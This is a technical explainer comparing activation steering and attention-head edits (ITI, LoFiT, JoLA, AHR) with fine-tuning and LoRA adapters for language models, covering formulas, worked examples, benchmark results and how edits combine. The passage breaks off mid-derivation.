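# Combining activation interventions at inference as an alternative to fine-tuning and adapters

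## What activation interventions and adapters change in a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay the same between conversations. Developers often want a general model to behave in a particular way, such as answering briefly or not flattering the user. The usual method is fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the wanted behaviour. A variant that needs less computation trains a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also developed activation interventions, which alter the numbers the model computes while producing an answer and leave all the weights unchanged.

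An intervention for one behaviour can consist of only a few thousand numbers. A developer could in principle store several, such as one for brevity and another for truthfulness, and combine them as needed instead of training a model or an adapter for every behaviour or domain. How well this can work depends on what each method changes inside the network.

### From tokens to activations

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up each token in a table that holds one vector per token, the token's embedding. A vector here is simply a list of numbers. Its length, d, is in the hundreds in small models and can reach the tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Practical Review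 of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) puts the update in one line:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here h(l−1) is the token's vector as it enters layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention heads, f(l) is the output of its feed-forward block, and h(l) is the vector that goes on to the next layer. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step that keeps the numbers in a workable range.)

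The running vector is called the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. It does no processing of its own. A component "writes" to the stream by adding a vector to it and "reads" from it by multiplying the stream by a weight matrix.

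Attention heads move information between tokens. For the token at position i, a head computes a weight for that token and for each one before it, and these weights sum to one. It then adds up the transformed vectors of those tokens in proportion to the weights. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the head's output as

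Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, aᵢⱼ is the attention weight that position i gives to position j, W_V is a matrix that squeezes the stream into a smaller vector (often 64 or 128 numbers), and W_O is a matrix that expands the result to full length again. In the sentence "The capital of France is", a head might put most of its weight on "France" and so carry information about France to the last position, where the next word has to come from. The heads of one layer run in parallel and their outputs simply add up, which is why it is possible to edit a few heads and leave their neighbours alone.

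The feed-forward block works on one token at a time and computes g(x W_in) W_out. The matrix W_in multiplies the stream x, the nonlinear function g acts on each resulting number separately, and the matrix W_out brings the result back to length d. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

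All the vectors along this path are activations, which the model computes anew for every input, while its weights persist. Elhage and colleagues note that whatever a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a vector inserted at layer 13 reaches every layer above. Halfway up a 50-layer model, the layers below hold about 100 times as many feed-forward neurons as the stream has dimensions. Different pieces of information therefore have to share directions, and a vector meant to change one can disturb another.

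Some recent models widen the residual stream into several parallel streams, which learned matrices mix at each layer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a model family from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this design. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, point out that most techniques for studying model internals assume a single stream. They trained a small model with four streams, numbered 0 to 3, and found them unequal. When they erased streams 1 and 3 together, restoring stream 3 alone repaired about 82% of the damage to the model's predictions, and restoring stream 1 alone repaired about 67%. Anyone who steers such a model has to choose which stream to add a vector to. The standard steering experiments used Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, which have only one stream.

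### Changing weights and changing activations

Full fine-tuning replaces each weight matrix W with

W′ = W + ΔW

where ΔW is the total change that training makes. The training algorithm runs example texts through the model, compares its predictions with the wanted tokens, and works out for every weight which small adjustment would have made the wanted tokens more probable. It makes the adjustment and repeats. Because ΔW is as large as W, each fine-tuned version is a complete new model.

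The low-rank adapter, or LoRA, restricts the form of the change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, keep W fixed and write the update as a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is much smaller than d or k. With r = 4, the adapter for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has only 8,000 trained numbers, compared with the matrix's million weights. Training adjusts only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter has no effect at first. When r = 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, and for an input x the adapter adds b multiplied by the number a·x. This number measures how far x points along a, and it sets how much of b is added. A rank of r allows r such pairs of directions. After training, a developer can add BA into W, which leaves the model exactly as fast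 as before, or keep the adapter separate and swap it for another.

Steering leaves W alone and changes the activation:

h′ = h + αv

The vector h is the residual stream for a token at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, also of length d, and α is the steering strength. If v points in the intended direction, a positive α makes the behaviour more likely and a negative α makes it less likely. Setting α to 0 leaves the original model unchanged. A head edit is a similar intervention applied to the output of selected attention heads before that output is added to the residual stream.

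Plain steering adds the same vector for every input, whereas a LoRA's contribution depends on its input x. This difference is not absolute. Some steering methods use a gate, a small learned function that sets the steering strength α from the current activation, and *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) derives steering vectors from trained adapters by approximation.

| Method | What changes | How a developer obtains it | When it acts |
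|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All weights: W + ΔW | Training on examples, before use | On every input to the new model |
| LoRA | Selected weight matrices: W + BA | Training A and B on examples, before use | On every input while the adapter is in place |
| Steering vector | Activations: h + αv | Averaging recorded activations or training v, before use | While the model runs, at chosen layers and tokens |
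| Prompt | The input text | Writing instructions or examples | While the model runs, for as long as the text is in its context |

Steering therefore has a learning stage too. People sometimes call it adaptation without training, which is accurate for only some ways of finding v.

### How to compute a steering vector

The best-known recipe is contrastive activation addition, or CAA, from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They took multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which displayed a behaviour (accepting correction, for example) and one its opposite. From each question they made two prompts, identical except for the answer letter at the end. They ran both prompts through the model, recorded the residual stream at the answer letter, subtracted one record from the other and averaged over all the questions:

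v = (1/N) Σₙ (hₙ⁺ − hₙ⁻)

N is the number of pairs. For question n, hₙ⁺ is the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour, and hₙ⁻ is the activation for the answer that does not.

Suppose that a model's stream had only two dimensions and that there were two pairs. The positive activations are (4, 1) and (2, 3), and the negative ones are (1, 2) and (1, 0). The differences are

(4, 1) − (1, 2) = (3, −1)

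(2, 3) − (1, 0) = (1, 3)

and their average is v = (2, 1). The two pairs agree that the behaviour goes with a larger first number. They disagree about the second, and averaging dampens the disagreement, which is why Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs where an earlier method had used one. Subtracting the mean of the negatives, (1, 1), from the mean of the positives, (3, 2), gives the same v. Pairing makes no difference to the arithmetic. Its value is that the question's topic and wording occur on both sides and largely cancel.

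Steering adds a multiple α of a vector v to an activation. With v = (2, 1), an activation of (0, 1) becomes (2, 2) at α = 1, (4, 3) at α = 2 and (−2, 0) at α = −1.

The layer and the strength must still be chosen. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They added the vector at every token after the user's prompt and kept to moderate strengths, because the text deteriorated beyond a certain point. The procedure needs only forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the model from input to prediction, and no gradients. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compare mean-difference vectors with vectors that they trained with gradients to make the wanted responses more probable. Training such a vector takes more computation, but at run time it is also just added to the activations.

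### Merging adapters by weighted addition

A developer with one adapter for short answers and another for a formal tone may want both at once. They could train a third adapter on both sets of data, but with more adapters there are soon too many combinations to train one for each. Adapter merging is an attempt to get the combined behavior from the existing adapters.

Its simplest form is task arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) for fully fine-tuned models. Let θ_pre stand for all the weights of the original model and θ_t for the weights after fine-tuning on task t. The task vector is the difference, τ_t = θ_t − θ_pre, and the merged model is

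θ_new = θ_pre + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + …)

with the scaling factor λ set by trial on held-out data. Using eight image-classification tasks, Ilharco and colleagues found that a model with two task vectors kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models. With all eight vectors in one model the best result was 91.2%. So the sum works, and it loses more as it grows. Subtraction works as well: they fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, subtracted the resulting task vector from the original weights, and saw the share of toxic outputs fall from 4.8% to 0.8%.

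For LoRA adapters, Kunda and colleagues give the weighted sum as

ΔW(s) = s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + … + sₙΔWₙ

where ΔWₖ = BₖAₖ is the k-th adapter and sₖ its weight. The products have to be summed, not the thin matrices themselves, because (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) contains the terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which no training run ever produced. The counterpart for steering is h′ = h + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂, and the two formulas look reassuringly alike. Neither guarantees that the behaviours add up as the numbers do, since the attention weights and the function g are nonlinear.

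### Why prompting has to be in the comparison

A developer who wants shorter answers can also ask for them in the prompt. The request's tokens pass through the model's layers, and attention heads carry information from them to later tokens, so prompting, too, changes activations without changing weights. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats prompting as a form of activation steering that simpler interventions can learn to imitate.

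Steering results are easy to misread without a prompt for comparison. On questions about accepting correction, Panickssery and colleagues used a steering vector to raise the average probability of the matching answer in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 0.57 to 0.83. This was only slightly better than the 0.79 they got with a written instruction alone. Across their seven behaviours, the vector scored higher than the instruction on four and lower on three. Combining the two gave 0.93 on the correction questions, which is a better argument for steering than the 0.83. Panickssery and colleagues concede that more work on the prompts might have raised their scores.

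Steering has performed less well on later benchmarks. On AxBench, prompting came first and fine-tuning second. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored outputs from 0 to 4 on a combination of the target behaviour, instruction-following and fluency. On Gemma-2-9B, a plain instruction averaged 3.10 and a mean-difference vector 1.98, even though the experimenters tuned the vector's strength on validation data and did not tune the instruction. Within the category of language features, the vector scored higher than the instruction on broad aims such as making the text more redundant (2.98 to 2.72), but far lower when the aim was an exact string of characters (0.14 to 3.21). Newer steering methods that vary the strength from token to token have narrowed the gap. In *Steer Like the LLM*, they compare well with prompting on AxBench and on personas, but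 prompting still does better on IFEval, a benchmark with more complex instructions.

Beating the unmodified model therefore shows only that an intervention has an effect. To show that it is worth using, it has to beat a prompt developed with comparable effort, or improve on that prompt's results when the two are combined.

### Controlling a behaviour and adapting to a domain

Tone, length and truthfulness are behaviours, meaning they concern how a model uses what it already has. Making a model write more formally, for example, changes its behaviour. Domain adaptation supplies what the model lacks, such as a specialist vocabulary, a skill or new facts like a statute passed after its training ended. Truthfulness counts as a behaviour because a vector can make a model more likely to give a correct answer that its weights already support, but has no obvious way to supply a fact that training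 never included. An adapter trained on legal documents may change both style and knowledge, so it is a poor comparison for a vector that changes only style.

The clearest measurement of this distinction comes from image and video models. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) compares steering vectors with LoRA adapters of the same size. When the original training was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, the vectors matched the adapter on three models. On a fourth, Wan2.1, they recovered 111.9% of the gain from reinforcement learning, while the adapter recovered 69.7%. When training had taught the model new content, the appearance of six fictional people, the vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain and the adapter recovered more. These results fit the distinction, although the vectors still recovered most of the gain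 on new content. The percentages may not carry over to language models.

*Steer2Adapt* (2026) combines steering vectors for what it calls domain adaptation, but the method depends on the model already having directions relevant to the target domain, and unrelated directions can harm performance. This is closer to selecting among existing abilities than to teaching new ones. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) recommend changing the weights when the new behaviour should be global and persistent, and steering when it should be temporary or depend on context. Prompts don't fit neatly into this division, because they can supply new information, such as the text of a new statute, without changing the weights.

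### Four tests

Ostermann and colleagues list eight criteria for judging adaptation methods, including ease of use and reversibility. The four most important tests for replacing several adapters with several interventions are how well the interventions combine, their side effects, their reliability and the resources they use.

Composition means that several separately learned changes, applied together, all show up in the same output. Interference is the failure to do so. If a second behaviour had the steering vector (−1, 2), adding it to the (2, 1) of the earlier example would give (1, 3), halving the push along the first dimension. Ostermann and colleagues remark that adaptation research rarely measures composition directly.

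A side effect is a change the intervention was not meant to make, such as a drop in arithmetic accuracy caused by a politeness vector. To find side effects, experimenters have to test abilities and behaviours unrelated to the target.

Reliability is how consistently the effect holds across inputs, on another model, and after the developer trains the same model further. An average can hide differences between inputs, since a vector may push most answers the right way and some the wrong way.

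Learning a change takes data and computation, storing it takes space, and applying it can add time to each answer. These requirements also depend on the number of users. Merging a LoRA into the weights removes any added delay, but that copy of the model then has only one setting, so requests that need different behaviours are awkward to process in the same batch.

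## The case for replacing adapters with edits to attention heads

The case for replacing adapters assumes that a behaviour, such as answering truthfully, depends on a small number of places in the network, that a developer can learn an edit to those places from little data, and that edits learned separately still work when added together. If all three assumptions hold, N edits are enough for all 2^N combinations of N behaviours, because each edit can be turned on or off independently. Twenty edits would cover more than a million combinations, far too many to fine-tune a model for each.

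Developers can also merge adapters, which gives the same 1,024 combinations from ten training runs, although Ilharco and colleagues found with fully fine-tuned models that performance losses grow with the number of tasks. N head edits should therefore be compared with N merged adapters, not with 2^N separately trained models. Head edits are the better choice only if they take fewer resources to learn or use, or interfere less with each other when added.

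If truthfulness depended on one group of heads and brevity on another, a developer could edit either group without changing the other, which might limit interference between the edits. A typical LoRA doesn't allow this separation because it changes weight matrices in every layer.

There is good evidence that a few heads can control a behaviour. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injected a signal into a model at one position and checked whether the model reported that position. Swapping the outputs of selected heads between runs with and without the injection made such reports more or less common. The selected heads were 2.8% to 4.2% of all heads in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. But each swap needs a recording from a second run on a matching input. A reusable edit has to be something fixed, such as a vector, that works on inputs the developer has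 never seen.

### Computing an edit: Inference-Time Intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI; Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first well-known edit of this kind. Li and colleagues worked mainly with LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, and with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite answers based on popular misconceptions, such as "What happens if you smash a mirror?" A simple classifier applied to the model's activations could tell true answers from false ones, with an accuracy about 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model gave true answers itself. Li and colleagues concluded that the model had information about the truth that it was not using, and they looked for a way to make it use that information.

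Their method has four steps.

1. **Probe each head.** Li and colleagues paired every question with its listed true and false answers, which gave 5,918 pairs, and ran each pair through the model. At the last token they recorded the output of every attention head, before the matrix W_O expands it. For each head they fitted a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from this small vector whether the answer is true. They fitted it on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Many heads did no better than guessing (50%), while the best one, in layer 14, reached 83.3%.
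2. **Choose the top heads.** They ranked the heads by probe accuracy and kept the best K. After trying several values they settled on K = 48, or just under 5% of the model's 1,024 heads.
3. **Compute the offset.** For each chosen head they subtracted the average activation for false answers from the average for true ones. This is the same difference of means as in contrastive activation addition, applied to a single head. They also measured σ, the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, so that the push would suit the head's normal range.
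4. **Add it during decoding.** Whenever the model computes the next token, the offset is added to the output of each chosen head.

With z_h for the output of head h, θ_h for the direction found in step 3 and α for the steering strength, the edited layer adds

Σ_h (z_h + α σ_h θ_h) W_O,h

to the residual stream, where W_O,h is the part of W_O that belongs to head h. For heads outside the chosen set, θ_h is zero. Li and colleagues used α = 15.

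The score for inference-time intervention (ITI) was the share of answers that were true multiplied by the share that were informative, so a model could not do well by always replying "I have no comment". An edit learned from 5% of the questions raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 43.5%, while fine-tuning all the weights on the same amount of data gave 36.1%. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, ITI doubled the score from 32.5% to 65.1%, but half of the questions were available for learning the edit.

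Prompting did better than the edit, as it later did on AxBench. A prompt with a few worked examples brought LLaMA-7B to 49.5% with no intervention, and adding ITI to that prompt gave 51.4%. As Li and colleagues raised the strength of the edit, the model also became less helpful, declining to answer more questions, and past a certain point the combined score fell.

When they edited only the best 48 heads, the score was 42.3%, compared with 35.4% when they edited all the heads, with each version at its own best strength. So for truthfulness, it helped to concentrate the edit on a few locations. The edit also needed little data, since the gains levelled off early as they added training questions. It carried over modestly to other question sets, with accuracy on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, rising from 46.6% to 51.3%.

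Nothing in the offset depends on the input. Li and colleagues point out that, however many heads they edit, the intervention comes to one constant vector per layer,

α Σ_h σ_h θ_h W_O,h

which a developer can store permanently in the layer's bias, a vector that the layer adds to its output anyway. A head edit of this kind is therefore a steering vector for the residual stream, built up from the contributions of selected heads.

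### Training an edit: LoFiT

*LoFiT* (localized fine-tuning; Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) also edits a few heads, but it trains the offsets instead of computing them from averages. It has two stages, and the model's own weights stay frozen in both.

The first stage selects the heads to edit. Each head's output z becomes (1 + A) ⊙ z, where A is a vector with one scaling factor for each number in z, and ⊙ multiplies element by element. A starts close to zero. Training adjusts the factors of all heads to make the right answers more probable, while a penalty on their size pushes most of them back towards zero. Yin and colleagues then rank the heads by the norm (overall size) of A, reasoning that a head matters for the task if training rescaled it strongly. They keep the top K heads and discard the scaling factors.

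In the second stage, each selected head gets an offset v, so that z becomes z + v, and training adjusts the offsets on the same data. The finished model keeps only these offsets and adds them at every token.

Yin and colleagues tested LoFiT on Gemma-7B and on Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using at most 500 training examples per task. Their main tasks were TruthfulQA, CLUTRR (working out how two people in a short story are related) and MQuAKE (reasoning from a made-up fact in the prompt). On Llama 2-7B, LoFiT averaged 74.3% with 3% of the heads edited, compared with 46.4% for ITI and 38.8% for the unmodified model. They edited about 10% of the heads when comparing LoFiT with adapters.

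| Model | Numbers trained, LoFiT / LoRA | Truthfulness and reasoning (%), LoFiT / LoRA | Commonsense and mathematics (%), LoFiT / LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 12K / 3.21M | 75.9 / 77.1 | not tested |
| Llama 2-7B | 12K / 4.19M | 74.1 / 72.6 | 60.7 / 62.0 |
| Llama 2-13B | 20K / 6.55M | 75.6 / 75.1 | 69.1 / 70.4 |

The differences between LoFiT and LoRA are small, and each method leads on some tasks. LoFiT's lead on Llama 2-7B comes mostly from TruthfulQA, which counts twice in the average because Yin and colleagues score it in two ways. On MQuAKE, LoRA scored 75.0% and LoFiT 73.7%. On the commonsense and mathematics tasks for the same model, nearly all of LoRA's lead comes from SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, where it scored 56.7% and LoFiT 52.3%. Yin and colleagues suggest that such tasks draw on knowledge memorised in the original training, and that training more parameters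 helps bring it out. This fits the distinction between controlling a behaviour and adapting to a domain, but an average gap of one or two points is weak evidence for it.

LoFiT's clear advantage is its small size. Yin and colleagues claim that it has 20 to 200 times fewer trained parameters than other methods, but the gap with LoRA is larger. Editing 96 heads with 128 parameters each takes 12,288 parameters, while their LoRA for Llama 2-7B has 4.19 million, about 340 times as many. This ratio counts only the parameters a developer has to store. During training LoFiT also fits scaling factors that it later discards, and with those included it trains about 3% as many parameters as LoRA. LoFiT also did better than LoRA on the two reasoning tasks with 100 examples or fewer. Between 300 and 1,000 examples, the methods performed about equally well.

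Yin and colleagues also checked how training the chat version of Llama 2-7B on TruthfulQA affected its scores on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and MMLU, an exam-style test of general knowledge. The unmodified model averaged 60.0% across the three, compared with 60.5% after LoFiT, 58.8% after LoRA and 56.9% after ITI. On these tests, LoFiT's small trained edit preserved other abilities better than the LoRA adapter did, and ITI's computed edit did the most damage.

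The same experiments weaken one of ITI's original claims. Li and colleagues had found that their edit beat fine-tuning on truthfulness, but their fine-tuning only rewarded true answers and punished false ones. Yin and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA with direct preference optimization, a more suitable method that learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. GPT-4 then judged the written answers of Llama 2-7B for truth and informativeness. The LoRA adapter scored 56.6%, well ahead of ITI's computed edit at 42.6%, and LoFiT scored 58.9%.

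### Learning which heads to edit

LoFiT requires the developer to decide how many heads to edit. It also picks heads by how much training rescales them, although the final edit is an addition. Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, merged the two stages into one. Their method, JoLA, changes each head's output to

z′ = (1 + g_m m) ⊙ z + g_a a

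where m is a vector of scaling factors, a is an offset, and g_m and g_a are two learned switches between 0 and 1. All switches are open when training starts. A penalty on the expected number of open switches gradually closes those that contribute little, and a head with both switches closed behaves as in the original model. Training thus settles which heads to edit, whether to scale or shift them, and by how much. (Lai and colleagues call the switches gates, but after training they are constants and do not respond to the current activation.)

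Lai and colleagues trained on 200 examples per task for 26 tasks. On eight commonsense tasks, JoLA raised Llama 3.1-8B's score from 53.7% to 70.6%, while LoRA raised it to 66.6%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, JoLA scored 47.0% and LoRA 42.1%. JoLA also outscored LoRA on average with Qwen2.5-7B, and on the six tasks they tried with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

LoFiT did surprisingly badly in these experiments, scoring 27.8% on MMLU-Pro compared with 40.0% for the unmodified model. Part of the reason may be that Lai and colleagues didn't tune every rival method for each of the 26 tasks, which would have taken too long. They instead tried five settings per method and reported the average. That is a fair measure of how a method performs without careful tuning, and LoFiT looks fragile by that measure. But it doesn't show what LoFiT or LoRA can do at their best, and the margin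 over LoRA might shrink with proper tuning.

A later method, attention head reweighting (AHR), makes even smaller edits. In *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting*, Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues (2026) train one number β for each head and multiply the head's output by 1 + β. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 needs only 672 trained numbers. They tested AHR on six text-classification tasks, including the detection of phishing links and of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. With 10 training examples, AHR averaged 75.0% over four models and LoRA 68.3%. With 100 examples, LoRA was about level with AHR, at 83.1% to 82.7%. Oikarinen and colleagues found that other fine-tuning methods do better from about 300 examples onwards.

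They attribute the pattern to overfitting. A method with few trained parameters cannot memorise the quirks of a tiny dataset, but it also cannot make use of a large one. AHR can only turn existing heads up or down, which may be why they found it better suited to simple outputs such as class labels than to fine control of longer text. The premise that an edit needs little data therefore holds up well. Head edits look strongest with dozens of examples, but their advantage fades once there are several hundred.

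Lai and colleagues compared edits to heads, feed-forward layers, bias terms and hidden states, and found heads the most effective. But Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, call such choices trial and error and argue instead for steering the output of the whole layer, after the attention, feed-forward block and residual stream combine. Their method came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average. However, it trains 0.04% of the model's parameters, about 200 times LoFiT's share for Llama 2-7B, so it is much closer to an adapter in size.

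### How much the choice of heads matters

LoFiT selects heads differently from ITI, and it trains the offsets instead of computing them. To separate the effects of these two changes, Yin and colleagues trained offsets on heads chosen with ITI's probes. On Llama 2-7B, training accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The average over the three main tasks, with one score for each task, was about 45% for ITI with its computed offsets, 72.5% for trained offsets on heads chosen in ITI's way, and 73.7% for trained offsets on LoFiT's own heads.

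LoFiT, JoLA and AHR learn by gradient descent from labelled examples, as LoRA does, so their success is evidence for small trained edits. The evidence for edits that a developer computes from a few recorded activations comes from ITI and similar methods, which did much worse in the same tests.

Random selection was an even harder test of the premise about location. Yin and colleagues trained offsets on randomly chosen heads and averaged 69.4% over the three models and tasks, compared with 73.4% for LoFiT's selected heads and about 38% for the unmodified models. Training therefore achieved almost nine tenths of the gain without first locating the behaviour. RED, which trains scaling factors and offsets throughout the network without selecting heads, averaged 74.5% on Llama 2-7B when TruthfulQA counts twice. This was slightly above LoFiT's 74.1%, but RED trained about 20 times as many parameters.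 Choosing heads carefully keeps an edit small, but trained edits in many different places can apparently produce the same behaviour.

The choice of heads mattered more on TruthfulQA than on CLUTRR. On TruthfulQA, editing random heads raised Llama 2-7B's score from 28.4% to 46.6%, and editing the heads LoFiT selected raised it to 58.1%. On CLUTRR the difference was under two points, and on the 13-billion-parameter model the random heads did slightly better.

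Yin and colleagues then trained offsets for one task on heads that LoFiT had selected for another. For TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, these heads were consistently worse than the task's own on all three models. The loss on TruthfulQA reached 10 percentage points, and on Llama 2-13B some heads from other tasks did worse than random ones. Using heads selected for CLUTRR was again unnecessary for that task. Pairs of tasks shared less than a third of their selected heads, though more than chance would predict, and the heads for different tasks were often in different layers.

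Oikarinen and colleagues found a similar mixture in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Most of the heads AHR changed were important for only one of the four tasks studied. One head in layer 14, for instance, attended to the word "Phishing" in the examples when the task was to spot phishing links, and showed no clear pattern on other tasks. But AHR amplified two heads in layer 15 for every task. Switching off those two lowered average accuracy from 70.7% to 66.8%, and doubling their output raised it to 71.7%. These heads seem to help the model learn from examples in the prompt, whatever the task.

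### Whether edits to different heads can be added

Edits for different behaviours might combine without much trouble if those behaviours use mostly different heads. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on two behaviours that a developer would want together. It applies ITI's method to a form of sycophancy in which a model abandons a correct answer when the user expresses doubt. On Llama 3.2-3B, the edit cut the share of correct answers that the model abandoned from 51.7% to 25.0%, while an instruction to stay truthful cut it to 37.5%. On Gemma 3-4B, the edit cut it from 40.7% to 34.4%, and the instruction had no effect. Steering the residual stream was less effective than editing heads on both models.

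Genadi and colleagues compared their sycophancy edit on Gemma with a truthfulness edit like ITI's. Of the 32 best heads for each behaviour, 32% were the same. The directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. Since the aim is to increase truthfulness and reduce sycophancy, this slight opposition suggests that the two edits would reinforce each other slightly, if at all. The truthfulness edit made answers more accurate but did not stop the model from giving way. The sycophancy edit made it give way less often, with little change in accuracy. Genadi and colleagues conclude that a developer could control the two behaviours independently, but they leave steering both at once to future work.

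Other behaviours have many more heads in common. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) traces a range of biases, in which a cue in the prompt draws the model towards a particular answer, to a single mechanism in a small set of middle and late heads. The position of these heads differs between model families, and in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the mechanism is much more spread out. A developer who learned one edit for each such bias might edit the same heads repeatedly. If two AHR edits each double the output of a shared head (β = 1 in both), adding them multiplies that output by 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, when each task only needed it doubled.

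Edits to different heads can still interfere. As the formula for ITI shows, each offset passes through W_O and adds a constant vector to the residual stream, and LoFiT's offsets do the same. If the edits for two behaviours contribute u₁ and u₂ from different heads in the same layer, all later layers receive h + u₁ + u₂. The two vectors may partly cancel, or together they may push the stream outside its usual range. Edits in different layers have a further problem, because an edit in layer 12, for example, changes the input to a head in layer 20 whose offset was trained on that head's normal input.

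Low overlap between heads is therefore a reason to try combining edits, but whether the edits work together still needs to be tested directly. The main results for ITI, LoFiT, JoLA and AHR all come from one learned edit at a time. Yin and colleagues mention that editing a small part of the network might help with model merging, but they did not merge any models.

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* that adding separately learned vectors together risks conflicts between them. They instead train all the vectors jointly, with gates and a penalty on vectors that point in similar directions. Joint training may well reduce interference, but it loses part of the appeal of the 2^N argument, because a developer who wants to add an eleventh behaviour may have to retrain the other ten with it.

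## The view that steering and fine-tuning are the same kind of change

A developer can store ITI's edit in a layer's bias, which is one of the model's weights, so the distinction between changing activations and changing weights is already unclear. Some researchers go further and treat steering and fine-tuning as the same kind of change, written in two ways. If they are right, a vector can replace an adapter whenever both change the activations in about the same way.

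### One formula for both

The argument starts from a single linear layer, which multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b:

output = Wh + b

Fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW and b with b + Δb. Steering adds mv to the output, where v is the steering vector and m its strength. Since Wh + b + mv = Wh + (b + mv), this is the same as changing the bias by mv. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put the two cases into one formula:

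output = (W + m₁ΔW)h + b + m₂Δb

The numbers m₁ and m₂ set the strength of each part. With m₁ = 0 and Δb = v, the formula describes steering. With m₂ = 0 and ΔW = BA, it describes a LoRA. Subtracting the original output leaves the change that the method makes:

m₁ΔWh + m₂Δb

The input h appears only in the weight part, so a LoRA's effect varies with the input and a steering vector's does not. The vector is also smaller. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it has 4,096 numbers, while a rank-8 LoRA has 65,536.

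A small example shows how the two can agree and disagree. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs and passes its input through unchanged, so W is the identity matrix and b is zero. The steering vector is (2, 1), with strength 1. The LoRA has rank 1, with column B also equal to (2, 1) and row A equal to (1, 0). Multiplying A by an input gives the input's first number, so the LoRA adds (2, 1) times that number.

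| Input | Output with the steering vector | Output with the LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| (3, 1) | (5, 2) | (9, 4) |
| (0, 2) | (2, 3) | (0, 2) |
| (−1, 2) | (1, 3) | (−3, 1) |

On the input (1, 3), the LoRA and the vector give identical outputs. On (3, 1) the LoRA pushes three times as hard as the vector, on (0, 2) it does nothing, and on (−1, 2) it pushes the opposite way. A rank-1 LoRA is in effect a steering vector whose strength the layer computes from each input, and a LoRA of higher rank can vary the direction as well. A fixed vector is a good substitute when that strength is about the same for every input that matters. Kunda and colleagues rely on this when they turn an adapter into a vector by averaging its effect over many inputs.

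The formula leaves out the rescaling steps between layers and treats steering as more rigid than it has to be. A bias acts on every token, for instance, while Panickssery and colleagues added their vectors only at tokens after the user's prompt. But the formula puts both methods on a common scale, which Xu and colleagues used to compare how each one trades control of a behaviour against text quality.

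### Copying a weight update by steering

Placing two methods in one formula is not the same as showing that one can do the other's work. Adila and colleagues asked when a change to the activations can reproduce the effect of a small weight update. They looked at the feed-forward block in the form that most recent models use:

f(h) = W_d (φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

The block multiplies the stream h by two matrices, W_g and W_u. It applies the nonlinear function φ to W_g h, then multiplies the result by W_u h element by element. The product, n, contains the values of the block's neurons. The matrix W_d maps n back to the length of the stream.

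The analysis is first-order, meaning it keeps only the part of an effect that is proportional to the change. For example, raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises x² by 0.21, and the first-order estimate is 0.2. The estimate is good enough for small changes.

A small update to all three matrices changes the block's output by approximately

(ΔW_d)n + W_d Δn

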